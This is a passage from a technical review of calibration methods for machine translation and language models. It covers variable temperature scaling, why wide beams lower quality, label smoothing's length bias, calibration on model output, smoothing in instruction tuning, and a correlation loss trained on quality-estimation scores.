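Kumar and Sarawagi's correction uses all three signals and leaves the translation model's weights unchanged. It begins with the end marker. At each step, the method computes coverage, c, the share of source words that have so far received total attention above 0.35. It then adjusts the end marker's log-probability, l:

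l′ = l + log σ(w₁(c − w₂))

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and w₁ and w₂ are fitted. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.8, for example, an end-marker probability of 0.5 falls only to 0.47 if coverage is complete, but to about 0.05 if coverage is one half, which makes the model much less likely to stop halfway through the source.

The next step gives every candidate token its own temperature:

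1/T = g(a) × h(l′)

where a is the entropy of the attention weights and l′ is the token's log-probability, adjusted if it is the end marker. Both g and h are tiny neural networks with outputs between 0 and 1, so T is always above 1. For the underconfident Transformer, Kumar and Sarawagi add 1 to each output, which puts T below 1. They fit everything by maximising the log-probability of the correct tokens on 2,000 examples, drawn equally from the training data and the development set, a held-out set for tuning. Since T differs between candidates, this method can change which token ranks first, unlike ordinary temperature scaling.

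The table compares both methods on test data. The BLEU scores use the usual beam width, 4 for the Transformer and 10 for the other models.

| System | ECE, original | ECE, single temperature | ECE, variable | BLEU, original | BLEU, single temperature | BLEU, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
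| English–German, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| German–English, GNMT | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| German–English, standard | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| English–German, Transformer | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 28.3 |

(GNMT is a recurrent design from Google, which both English–German recurrent networks also use.)

For the recurrent networks, a single temperature did nearly as well on ECE as the variable one, and slightly better in one case. For the Transformer, the single temperature raised ECE from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. Half of the fitting examples came from the training data, on which a model is usually more accurate, so the fitted temperature may have made the Transformer too confident on new text. The paper does not test this explanation.

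The BLEU columns show that a lower ECE does not guarantee better translations. For the English–Vietnamese system, the single temperature more than halved ECE but lowered BLEU by 0.2, while the variable temperature raised BLEU by 0.4. The variable temperature improved BLEU for only three systems, and the gains were small. For the German–English GNMT system, dividing log-probabilities by length gave the same 29.9 BLEU as recalibration, and combining the two gave 30.1.

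### Predicting the BLEU of a whole sentence

Token-level ECE says little about whether a finished translation is good. For whole sentences, Kumar and Sarawagi replace the probability of being right with an expected BLEU score:

expected BLEU(ŷ) = average of BLEU(ŷ, y) over translations y sampled from the model

The expected BLEU of a model's chosen translation ŷ is its average score against 100 other translations, drawn at random according to the model's probabilities and each treated as the reference. If the model matches the way people translate, sentences with an expected BLEU of 30 should score 30 on average against the real references. The gap between expected and actual BLEU, averaged over bins, is a sentence-level counterpart to ECE.

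The variable temperature reduced this error for all five recurrent networks. The English–Vietnamese system improved most, from 7.3 to 0.9, and the standard German–English system improved least in proportion, from 4.0 to 2.4. The Transformer's error stayed at 98.8. Kumar and Sarawagi explain that its samples were almost identical, which makes the expected BLEU very high. Such similar samples are odd for a model with underconfident token probabilities. The size of the error is also hard to explain, because expected BLEU cannot exceed 100 and the model's actual BLEU was about 28, which would suggest a gap of roughly 70.

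### Why wider beams can lower quality

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) drew attention to the loss of quality with wide beams. The best widths it reported were mostly between 30 and 50, and wider beams lowered quality, mainly because translations became shorter. In *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, the best width on one test set was 10. The review describes using a narrow search to hide the model's bias toward short outputs as "fighting fire with fire".

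Kumar and Sarawagi attribute the loss to miscalibration. They think length normalisation treats only the symptom, and they aim to remove the need for it, as does later work on summarisation. The table shows how much BLEU each system lost when beam width increased from 10 to 80 for the recurrent networks and from 4 to 12 for the Transformer.

| System | Loss, original | Loss, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
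| English–Vietnamese | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| German–English, GNMT | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| German–English, standard | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| English–German, Transformer | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Recalibration reduced the loss for five systems and slightly increased it for the eight-layer network, even though that network's ECE more than halved. These scores come from the development set, which also supplied half of the fitting examples, so the benefit on new text may be smaller.

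Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, trace much of the loss to untranslated copies of the source, which made up 1.1 to 2.0 per cent of the translations in the training data they studied. Their English–French model gives the first word of a copy a low probability, which matches the actual rate of copying, but after about three copied words it continues the copy almost with certainty. A narrow beam usually drops the copy at the first word, whereas a wide beam keeps it long enough that it can finish with a higher probability than any real translation.

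The researchers tested this by adding copies to clean training data. Replacing 1 per cent of the targets with copies lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. With the clean data, BLEU rose as the beam widened. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between ECE and BLEU would be, because they changed only the copies.

Good calibration does not prevent translations from getting worse as the beam widens. Suppose 2 per cent of the references for a sentence are copies of the source, and the other 98 per cent are spread evenly over 1,000 good translations. A model that matches these frequencies gives the copy a probability of 0.02 and each good translation 0.00098, so the copy is the most probable output, and a wider beam is more likely to find it. Kumar and Sarawagi themselves found that an English–French model from the same software library was well calibrated. Yet on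 500 sentences, the BLEU of Ott and colleagues' English–French model fell from 41.6 with a beam of 5 to 33.5 with a beam of 200. Miscalibration may explain part of the loss in some systems, but it cannot be the general cause.

Ott and colleagues also found that the model spreads its probability too widely. Even 10,000 random samples per sentence covered only 24.9 per cent of the total probability. Pairs of random samples from the English–French model had an average BLEU of 28.6 against each other, compared with 44.5 for pairs of human translations. The model therefore gives too much probability to unusual sentences and often too little to good ones. It was still well calibrated for groups of sentences, in that the total probability of its 200 best candidates closely matched how often the reference was among them.

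Wide beams reduce quality in some newer models but not others. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), a language model fine-tuned for German–English translation gained BLEU with wider beams, while its COMET score barely changed. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports a marked drop in quality in multilingual systems, where wider beams more often produce text in the wrong language.

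### Temperature methods for language models since 2024

More recent measurements suggest that language models can be underconfident when translating. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested Llama3-70B and Aya23 on translation from English into five languages. They counted a token as correct unless human annotators had marked it as part of an error. Average ECE was 10 per cent for Llama3-70B and 15 per cent for Aya23. Llama3-70B's probabilities mostly understated how often its tokens were correct.

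The different standard of correctness may explain some of the contrast with Kumar and Sarawagi's overconfident networks. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of "big" and "large" and writes "big". If half of the references have "big", the model's confidence is exactly right by Kumar and Sarawagi's measure. But if annotators accept both words, the output is always correct and 0.5 is far too low.

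In *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, Dinh and Niehues (2025) add up the probabilities of acceptable alternative tokens. Their method sorts the next-token probabilities, finds the last large drop and treats the tokens above it as acceptable. If the chosen token is in this group, its score is the group's total probability. Changing the temperature can't do this, because sharpening the distribution raises one alternative at the expense of the others. For one English–German system, the correlation between score and translation quality rose from 0.165 to 0.297. This is evidence that the new scores rank outputs better, but not that they match the frequency of correct outputs.

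Researchers have also developed new ways of fitting temperatures to language models, but have tested them mainly on questions. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* comes closest to Kumar and Sarawagi's idea. Its method adds a small network that uses the language model's internal state to set a temperature at each position. All candidate tokens at a position share that temperature, so their order never changes. On MMLU, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ECE of 29.8 per cent, which fell to 27.0 with a single temperature and to 12.5 with adaptive temperatures. The other two tests also used questions, but with free-text answers.

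In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) predict a single temperature for each new dataset from its unlabelled questions. For free-text answers, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and calibrate the probability of "Yes" or "No", which turns the task into classification. They name summarisation and translation as future work.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about adaptive temperatures in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. A single fitted temperature gave better results overall than one per token, which they say overfits to filler words. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and derived a confidence for each group. The adaptive method's developers averaged token probabilities instead, so the two results concern different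 kinds of confidence. Lamb and colleagues tested only short answers that are clearly right or wrong, and leave partly correct outputs such as summaries for later work.

Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024) tested a changing temperature on English–Chinese translation in *EDT*, raising it wherever the next-token probabilities were more evenly spread. They wanted a better balance between quality and variety, and did not measure calibration. Mattei and Loureiro note that balancing quality and variety is the more common use of temperature in language models, and that people usually set it by hand. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a temperature fitted to one dataset generalises poorly to others, so results from question answering may not carry over to translation.

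## Label smoothing in translation and in instruction tuning

Unlike temperature methods, which correct a model after training, label smoothing sets the training targets slightly below full certainty. Developers of translation systems have used it routinely since the Transformer appeared in 2017. More recently, researchers have applied it to instruction tuning, which trains a base model on written requests and suitable responses. Both uses have the same loss, but a translation's probability is the product of many token probabilities, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one.

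### The smoothed loss

Standard training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the model towards complete certainty. Label smoothing uses a softer target, which Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, write as

target_k = (1 − α) × y_k + α/K

Here y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token, K is the size of the vocabulary, and α is the smoothing rate, usually 0.1. The loss becomes

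loss = −Σ_k target_k × log p_k

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the correct token's target is 0.900003 and every other token's is 0.000003. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, show that this amounts to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = −log p(correct) + α × (z_correct − z̄)

where z_correct is the correct token's logit and z̄ is the average logit. The penalty grows as the correct token pulls further ahead of the rest. If one token is always right in a given context, the smoothed loss is lowest when its logit exceeds the others by about 12.6. The ordinary loss has no such limit.

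Many contexts allow several good tokens. If translators write "big" 60 per cent of the time and "large" 40 per cent, a model that fully minimises the smoothed loss assigns them probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36. Both probabilities are nine tenths of their original values, so "big" is still 1.5 times as likely as "large". A temperature of 2 would bring them closer together, at 0.55 and 0.45.

### Why smoothing shortens translations

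A limit of 0.9 per token does little to a single answer, but it compounds over a sentence. An output of ten tokens can have a probability of at most 0.35, and one of fifty tokens at most 0.005. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, express this as a penalty on the log-probability of an output with T tokens:

penalty ≈ T × log 0.9 ≈ −0.105 × T

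Beam search compares outputs of different lengths, so the penalty favours short ones. The shortest is an empty translation, which contains only the end marker. Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, which is higher than the probability of 121 tokens at 0.9 each. In theory, an exhaustive search would therefore rank an empty translation above any translation of 121 tokens or more, however long the source.

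Length normalisation removes this particular bias. Dividing the log-probability by T makes the penalty −0.105 for every output, so it cannot change their order. Liang and colleagues left normalisation out of their experiments because they wanted to explain the bias.

In real systems the empty translation wins much earlier. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, compared German–English models trained with and without smoothing:

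| | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token of the reference | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| The same for a 20-token translation | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| Log-probability of the empty translation | −8.94 | −9.41 |

The 20-token translation is more probable than the empty one only without smoothing. On these averages, the empty translation is more probable than proper translations of about 23 tokens or more without smoothing, and of about 19 or more with it. Smoothing also made the empty translation slightly less probable, so the change came entirely from the lower probability of proper translations.

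Label smoothing makes empty outputs more common, but they also occur without it. With a beam of 512, 43.0 per cent of the German–English outputs were empty without smoothing and 52.5 per cent with it. Shi and colleagues found that the end marker was a larger cause. Because every training sentence ends with the same token, whatever its length, the model gives that token too much probability at the start of the output. When they gave each sentence length its own end marker, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5 to 2.5 per cent, even though they still smoothed all the other tokens.

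Peters and Martins reached a similar result by replacing the softmax with a function that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Their models rarely gave the empty translation any probability, although label smoothing still made the problem worse.

Liang and colleagues tried to undo the bias during decoding. They subtracted a small constant from every token's probability, set negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. For English–German with a beam of 200, BLEU was 38.2 without smoothing and 37.2 with it. Subtracting the amount that smoothing adds in theory raised the smoothed model's score to 38.0, and subtracting a thousand times as much raised it to 39.3. The correction therefore also removes some error that smoothing did not cause.

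With a beam size of 4, label smoothing raised BLEU for three of the four language pairs tested and lowered it slightly for English–German, from 40.3 to 40.0. The gain was largest for English–Chinese, from 28.6 to 29.5, but with a beam size of 200, smoothing lowered that pair's score from 24.8 to 23.7.

### Calibration given the reference's words

Müller and colleagues tested whether label smoothing also improves calibration. They trained image classifiers and an English–German Transformer with and without it, and fitted a temperature to the unsmoothed models for comparison. They gave the Transformer the earlier words of the reference translation at each position, as Kumar and Sarawagi did. The table gives ECE in per cent.

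| Task | Neither method | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Images in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| English–German translation | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

In translation, label smoothing calibrated the Transformer almost as well as temperature scaling did. Changing the temperature of the Transformer trained with label smoothing made both its calibration and its BLEU score worse.

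Müller and colleagues conclude that calibration explains only part of label smoothing's gain in BLEU. Raising the unsmoothed model's temperature lowered its ECE and improved BLEU slightly, but not to the level of the smoothed model. The smoothed model also gave the reference tokens a lower likelihood than the unsmoothed model did at every temperature tested.

ECE also leaves out the probabilities of tokens ranked below the top one, and smoothing seems to remove information from them. Müller and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to copy its full set of probabilities. Using smoothing in place of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered the first network's error rate from 0.67 to 0.59 per cent but raised the smaller network's from 0.74 to 0.91 per cent. They attribute the smaller network's higher error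 rate to smoothing pushing all wrong answers towards the same score, which hides how similar each is to the right one. They did not repeat this test in translation, where beam search depends on the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens.

### Calibration on the model's own output

A translation system in use has no reference translation, so it must rely on its own earlier words when predicting the next one. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) therefore measured calibration on Transformers' own output in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*. On the English–German validation set, the model's ECE was 1.39 per cent when it was given the reference's earlier words and 15.83 per cent when it used its own, even though it was trained with label smoothing.

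They attribute the difference to exposure bias, the mismatch between the correct text a model continues in training and its own imperfect text in use. Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal" and the model writes "The committee adopted". In training, the next prediction still starts from "The committee rejected", so the model gets no practice in continuing from "adopted", which it has to do in use.

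When the output is worded differently from the reference, the fifth token of one may not correspond to the fifth token of the other. Wang and colleagues solved this with translation error rate (TER), which finds a small set of edits that turns the output into the reference. They counted tokens that need no edit as correct. If the reference is "the big house is old" and the output is "the large house is very old", "large" needs replacing and "very" needs deleting, so four of the output's six tokens are correct.

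This labelling counts "large" as an error even though it is a good translation. The rise from 1.39 to 15.83 therefore reflects changes in both the preceding words and the way tokens are checked, so it is not a pure measure of exposure bias. The role of exposure bias is also in doubt. If mistakes led to further mistakes, overconfidence should increase towards the end of a sentence, but Wang and colleagues found no such trend.

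Human labels suggest that the miscalibration is nonetheless real. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, marked each word in 200 Chinese–English translations and counted only definite mistakes as wrong. The model gave high probabilities to 35.8 per cent of the wrong words and low probabilities to 24.9 per cent of the acceptable ones.

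Wang and colleagues also retrained their English–German model with different settings. All percentages in the table are for a beam of 10.

| Label smoothing | Dropout | ECE | Overconfident tokens | Underconfident tokens | BLEU, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 25.49 | 58.3 | 9.6 | 23.03 | 22.90 |
| Ordinary | No | 14.99 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 24.51 | 24.58 |
| None | Yes | 20.75 | 52.3 | 10.1 | 27.52 | 26.93 |
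| Ordinary | Yes | 14.26 | 39.7 | 14.1 | 27.65 | 27.68 |
| Graduated | Yes | 5.07 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 27.76 | 28.07 |

With dropout on, ordinary smoothing lowered ECE by about a third. Wang and colleagues lowered it much more with a method they devised, graduated smoothing. They first trained a model with ordinary smoothing and recorded its confidence in each token of the training data. They then ran a second round of training with a smoothing rate of 0.3 for tokens with confidence above 0.7, no smoothing for tokens below 0.3, and a rate of 0.1 for the rest.

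Between the third row and the last, ECE fell by three quarters, but BLEU rose by only 0.24 with a beam of 10. With a beam of 100, BLEU rose by 1.14, so smoothing improved translation quality mainly when the search was wide.

That seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, whose smoothed English–German model did worse with a wide beam. Length normalisation may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues partially corrected for length, and smoothing raised BLEU from 25.91 to 27.81 in their English–German test with a beam of 30. Graduated smoothing would need such a correction even more, because ten tokens with targets of 0.7 have a joint probability of at most about 0.03.

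The lower ECE also came with more than twice as many underconfident tokens. Overconfident and underconfident tokens together rose from 53.8 to 60.7 per cent of the output, so the ECE must have fallen because individual gaps became smaller. Part of the increase may come from the threshold Wang and colleagues use, since they count a token as miscalibrated if the gap in its confidence bin exceeds the ECE. If they reset this threshold for each model, tokens from the graduated model counted as miscalibrated at gaps above about 5 points instead of 14.

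Larger models were slightly worse calibrated, even with smoothing. A Transformer has an encoder, which reads the source, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Deepening both from 6 to 24 layers raised ECE from 14.26 to 14.99 per cent. Deepening only the encoder left ECE almost unchanged, at 14.28 per cent, and gave a higher BLEU score than deepening both (29.09 against 28.86). Most current language models have only a decoder, so their developers cannot deepen an encoder instead.

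### Opposite rules for varying the smoothing

Lu and colleagues also vary the smoothing from token to token, but their confidence comes from a small extra network trained alongside the translation model. For each token, this network outputs a number c between 0 and 1, and the training procedure mixes the correct answer into the prediction:

p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

where p is the model's prediction and y is the correct answer. If the model gives the correct token 0.2 and c is 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.6, which lowers the translation loss. A second loss, proportional to −log c, makes this help costly. The network therefore learns to output a low c mainly where the translation model would otherwise do badly.

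The smoothing rate for each token then follows from

α_t = α₀ × exp(1 − c_t/c̄)

where α₀ is 0.1 and c̄ is the average confidence in the batch. The paper's wording is inconsistent. One sentence gives more confident predictions less smoothing, and the next calls the amount "proportional to its confidence level". The formula settles the matter, because α_t falls as c_t rises. Difficult tokens get more smoothing, which is the opposite of Wang and colleagues' rule. The table applies both rules to three tokens, assuming an average confidence of 0.8.

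| Confidence | Smoothing rate, Lu and colleagues | Smoothing rate, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0 |

(The two kinds of confidence are not the same quantity, so the comparison shows only the direction of each rule.)

Both rules beat ordinary smoothing on BLEU. Lu and colleagues' rule raised the score from 27.40 to 27.75 for English–German and from 30.03 to 30.82 for Romanian–English, with a beam of 4. Lu and colleagues did not measure ECE for any form of smoothing. A gain in BLEU is poor evidence that smoothing has improved calibration, because opposite adjustments can both improve BLEU. By Wang and colleagues' reasoning, Lu and colleagues' rule should leave more overconfidence in place, because it relaxes the limit on the most confident tokens.

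Lu and colleagues also describe the extra network's confidence as well calibrated, but their evidence is about how closely it tracks quality, not whether it matches how often outputs are correct. For English–German, the confidence averaged over a sentence correlated at 0.218 with human ratings, compared with 0.179 for the length-normalised sequence likelihood.

### The probability of whole sentences

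Smoothing can improve calibration for tokens and damage it for sentences. Liang and colleagues repeated Ott and colleagues' test on a model's 200 best candidates, with these results:

| Language pair | Smoothing | Total probability | How often the reference was included |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | No | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| English–German | Yes | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| English–French | No | 0.098 | 0.094 |
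| English–French | Yes | 0.025 | 0.095 |

The smoothed models gave these sentences about a quarter of the probability they should have had, while the unsmoothed English–French model was almost exactly right. This result and that of Müller and colleagues can both hold, although Liang and colleagues say they contradict each other. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of tokens and has a confidence of 0.88, a gap of only two points. Over 20 tokens, these figures multiply out to 0.12 and 0.08, so the sentence's probability is about a third too low.

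Their correction for length bias helped here as well. With a suitable constant, the total rose to 0.121 for English–German and 0.094 for English–French. The best constant differed tenfold between the two pairs, so a user would have to tune it.

### Smoothing during instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested whether label smoothing prevents the overconfidence that often follows instruction tuning. They trained Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three collections of requests and responses, once with the ordinary loss and once with a smoothing rate of 0.1. They computed the loss on the response tokens, as in translation. However, they tested the models only on multiple-choice questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows ECE on MMLU, in per cent, without and with smoothing.

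| Tuning data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 → 9.4 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 34.3 → 12.5 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 9.6 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 34.1 → 2.0 |
| OpenHermes | 7.1 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

ECE also fell in every comparison on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 percentage points on any of the three tests. (The paper gives identical HellaSwag figures in every column for the Alpaca-tuned Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B, which is probably a copying error.) The choice of tuning data also mattered, as Llama-3-8B was better calibrated on MMLU after tuning on OpenHermes without smoothing than after tuning on Alpaca with smoothing.

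Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why tuning harms calibration. They apply an earlier result that sets an upper limit on calibration error on unfamiliar data, based on how varied a model's internal features are, and cite evidence that fine-tuning makes those features less varied. They argue that smoothing counteracts this. The argument is suggestive at best, because the result gives only an upper limit and assumes that pairs of features follow a normal distribution.

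Memory use is one practical obstacle to label smoothing. Efficient training programs avoid storing the logit of every vocabulary token, but the smoothed loss depends on all of them. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that computes the loss in blocks, which cut memory use for 8,192 tokens from 28,000 to 1,164 megabytes.

### Small models with large vocabularies

When Huang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same data, label smoothing clearly helped the largest model but did much less for the two smaller ones.

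They trace this to the last step of the calculation. A model summarises the text so far in a list of D numbers, where D is its hidden size, and multiplies them by a matrix to get one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. If the matrix and the numbers have limited size, so do the logits. The highest probability the model can give any token is then

p_max = 1 / (1 + (V − 1) × γ), with γ = exp(−ρ × √(D × V/(V − 1)))

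where ρ combines the limits on the matrix and on the numbers. Huang and colleagues state their result as a minimum for the entropy, or spread, of the distribution, and this is the top probability at that minimum. With ρ = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, it takes these values:

| Hidden size | Vocabulary of 32,000 | Vocabulary of 256,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

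A small hidden size and a large vocabulary can keep a model from becoming very confident. Label smoothing only lowers confidence, so it has little overconfidence to correct in such a model and cannot help if the model is underconfident.

The mathematics shows that such a limit exists, but not that it constrains models in practice. A model can offset a small hidden size by learning larger weights, which raises ρ, and Llama models of different sizes differ in more than their hidden size. Gemma2-2B also fits the argument poorly. It has a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident model without smoothing and gained the most from it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its soft-capping, which compresses large logits, but by their formula, smaller logits should make high confidence harder to reach.

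### Smoothing in other languages

In a follow-up study, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used two translated versions of MMLU-style tests, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. They tuned the models on the same three collections, without adding data in low-resource languages. The table gives average ECE on GlobalMMLU, in per cent, without label smoothing and with a smoothing rate of 0.1.

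| Model | Base model | After Alpaca | After Tulu3Mixture | After OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.1 | 24.2 → 17.0 | 18.5 → 4.3 | 31.7 → 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 19.2 → 15.9 | 6.6 → 4.6 | 5.3 → 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 16.2 → 13.1 | 7.3 → 3.8 | 7.1 → 3.2 |

On this test, instruction tuning made calibration worse in all nine cases, and label smoothing reversed much of the increase in calibration error except after tuning on Alpaca. The improvements on MMLU-ProX were mostly smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B tuned on OpenHermes, smoothing reduced ECE only from 15.9 to 15.3 per cent.

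The paper describes the improvement as consistent across languages, but its detailed results include exceptions that are not visible in the averages. In Amharic, Mistral-7B's ECE after Alpaca tuning rose from 14.4 per cent without smoothing to 20.4 with a rate of 0.1 and 32.1 with a rate of 0.2. The model's answers became more certain as the smoothing increased, the reverse of the intended effect. In Bengali, the same model's ECE after OpenHermes tuning was already low at 4.2 per cent without smoothing, and it rose to 4.9 and 5.6 at the same two rates.

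A low ECE also means less in languages that a model barely knows. In Amharic, accuracy on four-option questions ranged from about 25 to 31 per cent, so a model could be nearly calibrated by giving each option a probability of 25 per cent. Smoothing pushes models towards such equal probabilities, but it does not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The limit of 0.9 per token cannot explain the improvement directly, because this study rescales the options' probabilities to add up to one. Suppose Gemma2-2B gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over its 256,000 tokens. After rescaling over four letters, its confidence in A is above 0.99999. Smoothing must therefore have changed the options' probabilities relative to one another, and neither study shows how.

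### No test of the newer models on translation

In both settings, smoothing usually reduced overconfidence in single tokens. The instruction-tuned models came close to calibration on many question sets. The older translation models still had most of their calibration error when generating from their own output, and they became severely underconfident about whole sentences. Multiple-choice tests cannot reveal either problem, because they score one answer and never require the model to continue from its own mistakes.

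Neither of the two instruction-tuning studies includes translation, and nobody appears to have published a test of label smoothing in translation with newer language models. Such a test would need to measure output length and sentence probabilities as well as ECE. It would also need to cover random sampling, which many chatbots use to choose each token, because a model that fully minimised the smoothed loss would draw one token in ten at random from the entire vocabulary.

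Real models trained with label smoothing may give unlikely tokens much less probability than the theory predicts. In Shi and colleagues' smoothed German–English model, the least likely first token had a log-probability of −17.7, far below the theoretical minimum of about −12.6. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which would remove most stray tokens.

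## Training a translation model's likelihood to follow quality scores

Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, collect several translations of each sentence, score them with a separate model, and train the translation model so that its log-likelihoods rise and fall with the scores. Temperature scaling and label smoothing, by contrast, adjust a model's confidence in single tokens and use no information about which of two whole translations is better.

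The scores come from a quality estimation model, a neural network that rates a translation against its source text, without a reference translation. Wu and colleagues mostly use CometKiwi-XXL, which belongs to a family of models trained on human ratings.

### The correlation loss

Suppose there are k translations of a source sentence x. Let zᵢ be the log-likelihood log P(yᵢ | x) of translation i, and qᵢ its quality score. The loss is

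L_Pearson = −(1/k) Σᵢ [(zᵢ − μ_z)/σ_z] × [(qᵢ − μ_q)/σ_q]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the k translations. Without the minus sign, this is the Pearson correlation between log-likelihood and score, which runs from −1 to 1. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the correlation.

Here is the calculation for four invented candidates, with an average score of 75 and an average log-likelihood of −7:

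| Candidate | Score | Log-likelihood | Score minus average | Log-likelihood minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −4 | −5 | 3 | −15 |
| B | 90 | −6 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 80 | −8 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| D | 60 | −10 | −15 | −3 | 45 |

The products average 10. The standard deviations are 11.18 for the scores and 2.236 for the log-likelihoods, and their product is 25, so the correlation is 10/25 = 0.4 and the loss is −0.4. Candidate A is the most probable but has only the third-best score. If training changed the log-likelihoods to −8 for A, −4 for B and −6 for C, the correlation would be 1 and the best translation would also be the most probable.

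The right order does not guarantee a perfect correlation. Log-likelihoods of −4, −9, −9.5 and −10 for B, C, A and D are in the right order, but their correlation with the quality scores is only 0.86 because the gaps between them do not match the gaps between the scores. Pairwise ranking losses, such as the one Zhao, Khalman and colleagues use for summaries, require only the right order.

Adding the same number to every log-likelihood, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. A model could therefore achieve a perfect correlation while giving all the good translations tiny probabilities. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, the ordinary training loss on the highest-scoring candidate:

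L = L_Pearson + L_SFT

### Results with 2,009 sentences

The training set has 2,009 English sentences. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 translations of each sentence into every target language. Wu and colleagues used these translations to train models from Tower and ALMA, two families of language models specialised in translation. They tested the Tower models with a beam width of 5 on nine languages from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition.

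The table gives scores from XCOMET, a neural metric that also marks translation errors. The second column is for Tower's official releases, which its developers instruction-tuned on 637,000 examples. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) trains a model to prefer one translation to another, in this case the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring one.

| Model and test | Official release | SFT on best candidates | CPO | Correlation loss with SFT |
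|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, English–German | 91.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 93.6 |
| 7B, nine languages | 85.5 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| 13B, English–German | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| 13B, nine languages | 86.7 | 86.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Mistral-7B, English–German | 92.6 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Mistral-7B, nine languages | 86.7 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 89.4 |

Models fine-tuned only on the best candidates did about as well as the official releases, so most of the further gain must come from the correlation term. All three models also beat GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 85.3, even though it had written their training translations. They might have done so by learning which of its translations to avoid, since imitation would not explain the improvement. The 13B model averaged 89.3 whether it trained on GPT-4o-mini's translations or its own.

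The correlation method's average advantage over CPO ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 points. CPO uses only two of the 16 candidates. In a test on Mistral-7B, its gains levelled off beyond eight candidates, while the correlation method kept improving.

The advantage was smaller for ALMA. For translation out of English, the gain over CPO was about 1.0 XCOMET points. The paper reports 2.0 because it gives the average score for the five languages as 94.43, when the correct average is 93.43. For translation into English, the gain was 0.35, and CPO did better for Czech and Icelandic.

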